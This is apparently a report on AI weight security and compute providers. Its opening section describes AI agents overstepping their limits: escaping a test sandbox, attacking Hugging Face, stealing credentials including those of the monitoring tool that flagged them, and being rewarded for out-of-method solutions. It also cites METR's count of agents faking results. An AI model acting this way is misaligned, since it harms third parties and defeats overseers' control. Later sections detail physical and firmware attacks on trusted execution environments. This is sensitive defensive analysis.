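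By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the two tests. An independent review by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

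### What each company controlled

The table divides responsibility for the July intrusion among five organisations. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Organisation | What it controlled | What went wrong there | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents, their sandboxes, the package store and the alarms on all of them | Agents escaped through the package store, and staff restarted the tests after earlier signs | Stop the tests in May or June, and cut the package store off from the internet |
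| JFrog | The code of the package store | The code had flaws that JFrog did not know about | Little, except find the flaws first |
| Modal | The machines, the isolation between customers and the security settings on offer | Nothing in the isolation | Look for unusual outgoing traffic and question it |
| Modal's customer | Whether its application required a login, and where it could connect | The application ran strangers' code | Require a login and restrict outgoing connections |
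| Hugging Face | Its dataset processing, internal credentials and alarms | A malicious dataset could run code, and stolen credentials opened far too much | Isolate the processing, narrow the permissions and respond sooner |

OpenAI had the most control and the earliest warnings, so it bears most of the responsibility. Only OpenAI could stop the agents. Modal could close one customer's application, and Hugging Face could expel the intruder from its own servers, but the agents would have kept running and looking for other routes.

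Modal is a better example than Hugging Face of how a customer's mistake can defeat a careful provider's work, though the main harm fell on someone else. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's compute provider, and some of its own defences were weak. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that a setup error had given one shared internal account full control of several groups of machines. Stealing that account's credential helped the agents more than any single unknown flaw did.

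OpenAI's own cloud provider, which the technical report does not name, was in a similar position. On 19 July, agents obtained valid credentials for part of OpenAI's cloud account and used them to create connections that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet. To the provider, these would have looked like a customer's ordinary instructions, so it could not easily have refused them.

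### Who noticed, and how long it took to connect the findings

OpenAI saw its agents misbehaving first, but Hugging Face recognised the attack on its servers before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and connected several of them. However, noze reports that several of the company's security tools produced warnings during the attack and that nobody raised their priority in time. The worst of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

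Hugging Face had expelled the intruder and published its disclosure before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The agents were still active inside OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July an alarm there flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and gained control of an underlying machine. One agent also solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

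The two companies linked their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found in an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the intrusion. It then reported that its evidence contained the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. As Willison points out, OpenAI learned that it was responsible by trying to warn the victim.

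The companies connected their findings 23 days after the alarm of 27 June, nine days after the agents first got secrets out of a Hugging Face server, and four days after the public disclosure. If they had exchanged technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection two or three days sooner and prevented most of the damage inside OpenAI. If Hugging Face already had the address of OpenAI's package store by then, a single question would have been enough to link the findings.

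Other AI developers' safeguards also slowed the response. Hugging Face's staff first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because the requests looked like hacking attempts. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. SANS, a security training organisation, says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell scattered test code from real malware.

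### Was it an ordinary failure of isolation?

Several critics think the role of AI has distracted people from familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run code, keeping permissions narrow and credentials short-lived, and monitoring the accounts that programs use. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but its techniques as familiar. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than a problem of alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend). Haldar would prefer an account as dry as an air-crash report to a story about excited agents.

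The chain of events largely supports them, and most of the measures that would have helped are decades old. If the package store had had no route to the internet, the agents could not have used it to get out, whatever they were trying to do. A login on the Modal customer's application would have denied them one base of operations, and narrower permissions at Hugging Face would have contained the damage.

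But the agents found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, then found more after OpenAI had closed the first. RAND's scale allows trust in ordinary software at levels below SL4, yet agents in a routine test found such flaws within days. Security that would stop a patient criminal may not stop a developer's own test agents, and a provider cannot know that a tenant is running them.

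OpenAI concludes that no single security control is reliable and that each security objective needs several independent ones. It has removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran, and now requires stronger isolation for risky code, with separate network limits on the sandbox and on the cluster around it. It also admits that it should have responded faster to early signs. When staff receive an alert of the most serious kind, they must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

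OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. Agents had received credit for answers they got by going outside the intended method, and they probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. OpenAI also ran these tests without some of the safeguards it used for customers. In later experiments, the instructions and software around its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

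That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for and tuning its monitors on this incident. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after the alarm of 27 June. Even so, OpenAI chose not to monitor dangerous tests as closely as ordinary products, though it could easily have afforded to.

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks afterwards that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations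 of the worst ones.

### What a provider can do about a dangerous tenant

A provider can limit in advance what a tenant can do. Modal says it never leaves an application open to strangers by default, and it recommends that customers who open one restrict where it can connect. A stricter provider could block outgoing connections from any program that runs strangers' code until the customer lists the destinations it needs. That would annoy some legitimate users, but it would have made the CyberGym application much less useful as a base.

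Providers can also reduce the harm from customers' leaked credentials. The 14 credentials that the agents found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A company that hosts public files can search them for tokens it issued and cancel any it finds, without waiting for the owner to notice the leak.

Suspension is the most powerful response and the hardest to use well. Cutting off a small customer's application does little harm if the alarm is false, but cutting off a leading developer could interrupt a service with millions of users, and on bare metal the provider may see only traffic and power use. As an intermediate step, the provider can block a machine's outgoing traffic but leave it running, which stops the attack and preserves the contents of its memory for investigators. The provider needs a contract that permits this and someone it can reach at the developer.

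Evidence can disappear quickly, particularly from containers that exist only for minutes. Hugging Face reconstructed most of the July attack from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from the container at Modal while fighting the intrusion. If somebody had deleted that container, the reconstruction would have been much less complete. A provider that suspects a tenant should therefore copy the relevant logs and disks before it cleans up, and keep the copies where the tenant's credentials don't give access.

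The provider may then have to warn companies with which it has no contract. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents in July's Hugging Face intrusion accessed four accounts on four outside services, only reading two of them, and that it was notifying the services' owners. A warning is most useful if it includes details the recipient can search for, such as addresses, account names and times. Providers may hesitate because they could wrongly accuse a good customer or, even if the warning is accurate, reveal a customer's secrets. Legal reporting duties set a minimum, but they seldom require one company to send another the technical details within hours.

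#### Joint playbooks

An incident playbook sets out who does what when an attack occurs. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) asked AI developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on an industry-wide approach to restricting or withdrawing a model that proves dangerous after release. That approach would have only partly covered the July incident, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

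In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems. It explains what companies can report and how CISA will use the information. On 28 July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released a post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident with advice for security leaders. It recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that companies decide in advance who may shut an agent down, according to a SANS article by one of the post-mortem's authors. The post-mortem does not settle who is liable or when the time limit for disclosure begins.

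None of these is a plan that a developer and its compute provider have agreed on and rehearsed together. Some companies may have such plans in private, but there was little sign of one in July, when OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face was a customer's enquiry. A joint plan would have to name someone at the provider who is authorized to cut the developer's outgoing traffic at any hour, and someone at the developer who can confirm within minutes whether the traffic belongs to a test.

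## Can technology free a developer from having to trust its provider?

A developer could worry less about its provider's staff if nobody at the provider could read the model running on the rented machines. Ordinary encryption cannot achieve this, because the machine must decrypt the weights before computing with them. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, judges it too immature for the size and speed of AI models. A newer cryptographic system, SPRINT, splits the computation among several parties. But according to *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI services, developers must fine-tune a model before SPRINT can run it.

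Confidential computing relies on hardware. The processor creates a sealed environment, called a trusted execution environment, encrypts that environment's memory, and blocks access even from the machine's operating system and hypervisor. It also disables debugging tools inside the environment and signs a statement, called an attestation, of what software is running there.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

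Suppose a developer wants to run a finished model on a rented virtual machine, following the white paper's reference design. It first encrypts the weights and writes a loader, the small program that will decrypt and run them. The provider receives a copy of the loader and can normally inspect its code, so the developer must not leave passwords in it. The hardware would not stop a loader that contained a hidden instruction to send the weights elsewhere. The developer therefore has to keep the loader short, check any outside code in it, and secure the computers that build it. If the provider wants to be sure that the loader won't leak its customers' data, both companies can compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical.

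The provider then starts the sealed environment. With Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, this requires an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with the SEV feature, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. They recommend SEV-SNP, a stronger version of SEV that also guards against tampering with memory. The provider must buy the right parts, turn the features on and keep the firmware up to date. The developer must ensure that debug mode is off and that the environment can contact only the services it needs.

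The next step is attestation, in which the machine's hardware computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it starts and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. The AI chip also has its own identity key, fused into the silicon. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the loader that the developer approved. The provider has to ensure that nobody extracts the signing key, and the developer has to keep its list of approved loaders current. If the developer replaces a flawed loader but leaves the old one on the list, an intruder can start the old version, pass attestation, and use the flaw to reach the weights.

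If the check succeeds, the key server releases the decryption key, encrypted so that only this environment can open it. To encrypt it, the server uses a public key that the environment has just generated and that is contained in the attestation. The weights are therefore only as safe as the server's rules for releasing the key. In the white paper's example, a thief takes over the developer's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights, changes the rule on the key, and decrypts them without touching the sealed environment. If the provider runs the key service, it must also stop its own staff from bypassing the rules.

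The loader can now fetch the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypt them, and pass them to the AI chip, which is separate from the main processor. In one method, the two chips exchange encrypted data through memory that anyone on the machine can see. In another, they encrypt the link itself, which the processor, the AI chip and any switch between them must all support. The provider must install compatible parts, and the developer's software must turn on the AI chip's protections before it sends anything.

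Finally, a user sends a prompt. The user's software can check the attestation, then encrypt the prompt so that only the sealed environment can read it. The AI developer Cohere sells such a service, and an Intel service checks the attestation independently, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The developer must make sure that its program doesn't log or save the conversation. The provider carries the encrypted traffic and keeps the machine running. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that an observer can still see the timing and size of messages and which model the user called, and that the operator can stop the machine. In a simpler arrangement, prompts are decrypted before they reach the sealed environment, so the weights stay secret but the provider can read the conversations.

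### What companies have designed so far

Anthropic published its own plan alongside the white paper, in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Most of its serving software would stay outside the sealed environment, where engineers could change it often without endangering the weights. A small loader on a separate virtual machine would hold the decrypted weights and would run only programs that several engineers had reviewed. Anthropic called this early research and had not found a well-established way to share encrypted memory with AI chips. Until it found one, it planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. The plan would therefore do more to limit how many of Anthropic's own engineers and programs had access to the weights than to reduce Anthropic's need to trust its providers.

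Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designs the servers and their chips, and publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it. A phone sends a request only after verifying that the server is running a published version. This design mainly reassures users that they can trust Apple. Few AI developers could copy it, because most buy their chips and rent their servers from other companies.

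Some other systems are harder for outsiders to check, and a developer that can't inspect a part has to trust its maker. *OpenPcc* objects that Google's Private AI Compute has closed source code and no program file available for inspection, and that Anthropic's white paper came without a working implementation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how Nvidia's protection works from scattered documents, because only one component was open source. Its researchers found weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia.

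Use of confidential computing is likely to grow anyway. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to live AI services. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

### The physical attacks of 2025

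A server's memory sits in separate modules that plug into the motherboard, so a confidential processor encrypts data before sending it there. Intel's earlier design protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. Its newer design protects up to a terabyte, but Intel gave up some security to do so. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can gradually learn which text stands for which data. The encryption also doesn't stop someone from replacing the current encrypted text with an older copy.

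In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploited this type of encryption. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Access it needed | Cost of equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The inside of the server and high-level control of its software; older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Memory protection in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
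| WireTap | The inside of the server; older DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel's SGX, by extracting the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | The inside of the server and control of its operating system; newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation for Intel's SGX and TDX, which also undermined Nvidia's; secret keys in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that passes signals along normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes signals. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a key stolen this way would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data.

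The same two universities then extended WireTap to current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their equipment is within RAND's budget for an amateur at SL1, so the price would stop almost nobody. Getting into the data centre and taking control of the operating system are harder. An outsider would need to break into both, but a provider's technician may already have that access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

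#### A stolen key works elsewhere

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, and could then sign false attestations for any machine. They combined these with a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer. Two AI and data-analysis applications passed the checks even though they ran with no protection.

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the damage from stealing an Intel processor's key spreads beyond that processor. Each processor has a unique key, so in principle a theft compromises only that processor's identity, but a key server cannot distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from a legitimate one.

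An attacker could therefore buy a server of a suitable type, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate a sealed environment, without opening a server in the developer's data centre. Guards at the provider's building would not prevent this. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key server, which an intruder in the provider's network might have. Chuang and colleagues recommend that key servers accept only processors on a list of machines known to be in secure places, or at least check that a machine is in a trusted cloud. Some blockchain projects have begun to do this. However, a developer that rents its machines needs the provider to supply the list and keep it accurate, so it depends on the provider's records as well as its physical security.

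#### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. They said that physical attacks were outside their threat models, which define the attackers a product should withstand. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no plans to fix Battering RAM. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a formal vulnerability notice for either DDR4 attack, because its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against tampering by someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that position after the attack on newer servers. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change the encryption in existing processors.

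The companies have sometimes done more than their threat models require. Intel offers an integrity mode on its newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In December 2025, AMD released updates as an extra precaution against a different attack that needed physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a product that many companies use in guarded buildings, but it conflicts with the promise that customers don't have to trust the cloud operator. A developer may use confidential computing because it doesn't want to rely on the provider's technicians, yet the protection works only if the provider stops those technicians from opening the server and installing a device. It is disputed whether developers' security promises cover these technicians. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing shortly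 before the attacks, treated restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as part of a trustworthy system.

According to the white paper, RAND requires sealed environments at SL4 and SL5 to protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their processors do not provide this protection, so a developer aiming for either level would need another barrier, such as an enclosure that detects tampering.

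Confidential computing is still worthwhile at lower levels. An administrator who might otherwise copy weights from memory at their desk must instead enter the data centre, open the right server and fit a device. A camera, a door log or an unexplained shutdown could expose the attempt.

### Attacks without a visit to the building

Attacks published in 2026 against AMD's SEV-SNP are more troubling in one respect, because they need no physical access. The attacker is a malicious host, which is what SEV-SNP is meant to protect against.

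AMD's processors contain a small security processor that sets up the protected memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious startup firmware could redirect traffic inside the processor and make the security processor set up the protection incorrectly. The attacker could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. According to Tom's Hardware, the firmware only had to skip two steps that normally lock the routing settings. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it.

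*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), a related attack, used a hypervisor to trick the same security processor into writing values the attacker chose. *StackWarp* (2026) broke SEV-SNP's protection against tampering through a flaw in how AMD's processors track a program's place in memory. All of these attacks are research demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to steal a model.

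The work of repair is easier to divide here than with the physical attacks. The chip maker has to issue a fix, the provider has to install it, and the developer has to make its key server reject machines that lack it. Sometimes the fix is a setting that already exists. AMD points to one in SEV-SNP as the answer to an attack that recovers secret keys by measuring a chip's power use. A provider that never turns on such a setting, or a developer that never checks for it, leaves the machine exposed.

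### Performance, many chips and hidden abuse

Confidential computing now appears to slow finished models only slightly. Speed was once an obvious objection to it, because encrypting everything that passes between chips takes time. Nvidia tested the open model Qwen 3.5 on its Blackwell chips with different numbers of users and different prompt and answer lengths, and found minimal overhead. However, Nvidia sells the chips, and its test did not cover training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

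Compatibility may be a greater nuisance. Nvidia warns in its operations guide that some features of CUDA, the software that programs use to control its chips, do not work in confidential mode. Some are fundamentally incompatible because they share access to memory outside the sealed environment. Engineers may have to rewrite parts of a training program they have spent months tuning, so the developer may decide to protect only the serving of finished models.

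Large models also run on many chips at once, and Nvidia added confidential computing for multi-chip systems in stages. On Hopper, it offered a protected mode for a server with eight chips. Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, was the first Nvidia system to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, and it encrypts every connection inside the rack, according to StorageReview (2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

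A rack of 72 chips is enough to serve a very large model, but a training run on 20,000 chips would need 278 racks, and the developer would also have to protect the network between them. The white paper leaves connections between AI chips outside its scope and does not cover training. A developer that also uses Google's or Amazon's own AI chips would have to repeat the work for each design. Gekker and colleagues note that the industry has no common standard for checking attestations from different makers.

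#### What the provider can no longer see

A sealed environment hides a tenant's activity from an honest provider as well as a dishonest one. If a customer uses a hosted model to plan attacks, the provider may see only encrypted messages of various sizes. AWS could not check for misuse on Bedrock as it does now if only the sealed environment could decrypt the traffic.

One answer is to run the safety checks inside the sealed environment. Anthropic suggests that its loader might refuse to run a model unless a safety classifier has approved the request. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers sealed environments as a way to monitor AI use without exposing the data. It notes that a purely cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer would slow the model by several orders of magnitude. With the checks inside, the provider would depend on the developer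 to write a good classifier and pass on its warnings.

Sealed environments would also make investigations harder, because any copy the provider made of their memory would be encrypted. Gekker and colleagues list this problem and the lack of suitable monitoring tools among the obstacles to wider use. The developer can reduce the investigation problem by deciding beforehand which security records the environment will release. It must choose them carefully, because a channel that can send out detailed logs could also send out model weights.

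### Other ways to depend less on the provider

Developers have several other options, which they can combine. The entries in the table are judgements about which duties each option removes and which it only moves to somebody else.

| Option | Duty it removes | Duty it moves | What the provider still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | None completely | Protecting memory from the host's software moves to the chip maker; checking attestations falls to the developer | Guards the building, updates firmware, keeps a list of machines |
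| Developer-held keys | None | Running the key server moves to the developer | Protects the machines that decrypt the weights |
| Bare metal | Securing a shared hypervisor | Securing the host's operating system moves to the developer | Guards the building; secures firmware and networks |
| Secure hardware for weights | Much of the defence of general-purpose software around the weights | Protection against tampering moves to the chip maker | Supplies power and connections; prevents sabotage |
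| Developer's own data centre | Auditing a provider at that site | All the provider's work moves to the developer and its contractors | Nothing there, but everything at other sites |

#### Who holds the keys

The provider's own key service is the most convenient place for a developer to keep decryption keys, but the provider's staff could in principle bypass its rules, and someone who stole the developer's administrator account could change them. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids both problems, but the developer must then build it securely, protect its connection to the provider, and write software that checks attestations correctly, which the white paper calls a challenging task.

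The third place to keep the key is inside the sealed environment, so that it never leaves. The white paper concludes that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make this necessary. This is awkward with some current products because the environment may have no permanent storage, so a developer may have to keep one environment running continuously just to preserve the key.

None of these arrangements protects a running model without confidential computing or something like it, so holding the key is more useful for protecting stored copies. Holding the key also lets the developer keep the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, which gives a thief fewer chances to use the server.

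#### Bare metal with confidential features

Nvidia's current documentation describes three ways to use its confidential computing, and recommends one of them to AI labs with dedicated machines. In that one, the developer controls the host and all the software on it. The developer doesn't have to trust the infrastructure's owner while the model runs, but must still trust its own host software and administrators. The other two isolate a virtual machine or container even from the host's privileged software.

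A developer on bare metal therefore has to trust fewer outsiders but control its own staff more tightly. If someone steals the password of one of the developer's administrators, the hardware will not block the thief as it might if the model ran in a sealed virtual machine. Bare metal suits a developer that has a strong security team and worries mainly about the provider. A smaller developer might be safer with a sealed virtual machine, even though it would then rely on the provider to manage the host.

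#### A safe that computes

Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case. The device would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to answer a prompt. This simplicity might let engineers prove mathematically that no command releases the weights.

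Banks already use tamper-resistant modules to protect encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need the power of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues want it to lose less than 10 percent of normal speed. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against states, and expect the complete module to be several years from production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a related enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

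Even with a perfect module, an attacker could query the model many times and train a copy on its answers, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem. A flaw or hidden function in the module would also affect every developer that bought it, so the maker's engineers and factories would become targets.

The agenda drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. Among possible AI security projects, they ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper. The authors' caution about timing makes the proposal more credible, but a developer that needs strong protection in 2026 can't buy a module.

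#### Owning the building

A developer with its own data centre can decide who opens a server, ban electronic devices near the weights, and keep its own list of trusted processors. It can also design the site for an isolated network from the start. These powers directly address the weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed, and a tenant can get them only by negotiating with its provider.

The developer must then secure the site well, but a developer building its first site lacks a hyperscaler's experience and economies of scale, and will probably hire contractors for construction, guarding and maintenance. If it replaces a provider's vetted technicians with a contractor's unvetted ones, it gains nothing. Ownership also puts the accounts, the keys and the building under one management, so a single dishonest executive might be able to override all of them. With a separate provider, the same executive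 would need an accomplice at the provider to reach the hardware.

Few developers could move everything to their own sites, least of all one that has committed to renting as much capacity as Anthropic has. Every machine that serves a model needs all or part of its weights, so a thief who fails at the developer's own site can try a rented site that serves the same model. The developer's own site gives the most protection to things kept only there, such as an unreleased model.

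## Do developers' security promises cover the provider's staff and buildings?

Developers of the most advanced models publish policies that include a promise to protect model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies and lists weight security as a common element. A developer that rents its machines makes this promise partly on behalf of another company, whose technicians and executives it does not hire or supervise. A public dispute in November 2025 concerned whether Anthropic's policy covers theft by such people.

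Anthropic had long known that its security depended on its providers. In its July 2023 post *Frontier model security*, Anthropic proposed that governments require AI companies and cloud providers that wanted public contracts to follow the same secure development practices.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Its main security promise was the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which belongs to Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's. The standard applied, for example, to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. For such models, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

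Anthropic's list of attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees" and state programmes that use untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, as well as roughly ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks from undisclosed flaws.

Anthropic narrowed the promise in a footnote to the words "internal employees". It would guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to "systems that process model weights", but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request such access, or insiders working for a state. The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" refer here to access, not skill. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in its version history.

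Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and described the safeguards in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Partners needed equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration tests, approval for access and "insider threat protections".

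### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. On the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, he published a criticism that he had sent to the company a month or two earlier. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues in five steps:

1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers.
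2. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The exclusion of insiders doesn't apply to them, because "insiders" means people who work at Anthropic. The exclusion of about ten powerful groups doesn't apply either. These teams would have no state backing and would not need undisclosed flaws, and if Amazon and Google counted, too many other organisations would also count for the total to stay near ten.
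3. Anthropic sends the protected weights to many ordinary data centres. Habryka infers this from the number of cloud regions that offer Claude.
4. A senior executive at one of the providers could give a team almost unlimited access to those machines, for example by having someone alter the entry logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another server. Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own there.
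5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic's white paper on confidential computing describes what would prevent this, and most data centres do not yet do it.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He was concerned about whether the policy meant anything. He did not think Anthropic's practice was especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security there would benefit the world. In a postscript he guessed, with little confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's and might be vulnerable to weaker attackers too.

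### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post: "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He wrote that this included cloud environments and that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. Clinton would not discuss particular partnerships. He later told Habryka that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed his concern.

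Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the threat was "out of scope for our RSP" (Responsible Scaling Policy). He also doubted that these companies had teams assigned to steal from partners with executives' approval, or that executives would agree to such a theft unless AI became far more capable. For models at the current level, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would be enough against them.

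Clinton's and Karnofsky's statements are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard at every site even if that standard did not cover some of the people who run the sites. But someone who read only Clinton's first reply could easily have concluded that the promise covered the provider's executives.

### Who counts as an insider?

Habryka had discussed the policy with five to fifteen people, many of whom knew something about security, and found nobody outside Anthropic who thought "insider" included a provider's staff. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. Karnofsky cited CISA's definition, which is broad enough to cover vendors and repair staff with regular access. He thought this was a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to guard against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. Companies also have their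 own reasons to vet such people and limit their number. RAND's report supports each view to some extent. One passage mentions company employees as just one example of insider threats, but almost every other passage mentions only employees.

The definition could greatly change how many people are excluded. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's version covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic. Neither explained how he had counted, so these are personal guesses.

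Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "systems that process model weights". A technician who can open a server has access to such a system but no permission to read the weights on it. Habryka counted people like this technician. Karnofsky had been thinking only of people with permission to read the weights, and said he did not know why the footnote used the broader wording.

This clarification shifted the dispute from the meaning of a word towards the security of particular data centres, which outsiders could not inspect. If the exclusion applies only to people authorised to read the weights, most of a provider's technicians and executives are in scope, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic met the standard, but he said he did not know all the details and the decision was not his. Habryka thought Anthropic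 probably did not meet it.

### What the text supports

Habryka's reading fits the wording of version 2.2 better. Anthropic attached the exclusion to "internal employees" and justified it partly by "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". A provider's technicians are not Anthropic's employees, and there may be many of them. The ASL-3 report also lists six ways a thief might attack. It treats attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain problem, and its examples of physical attacks involve Anthropic's offices and employees. It doesn't mention theft by a provider.

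Some of the wording favours Anthropic. Anthropic required "insider threat protections" from its partners, using "insider" for other companies' staff. Its promise was also weaker than Habryka's paraphrase, in which Anthropic committed to being "robust" to corporate espionage teams. A company can be highly protected against most attackers even if one unusually well-placed attacker would succeed.

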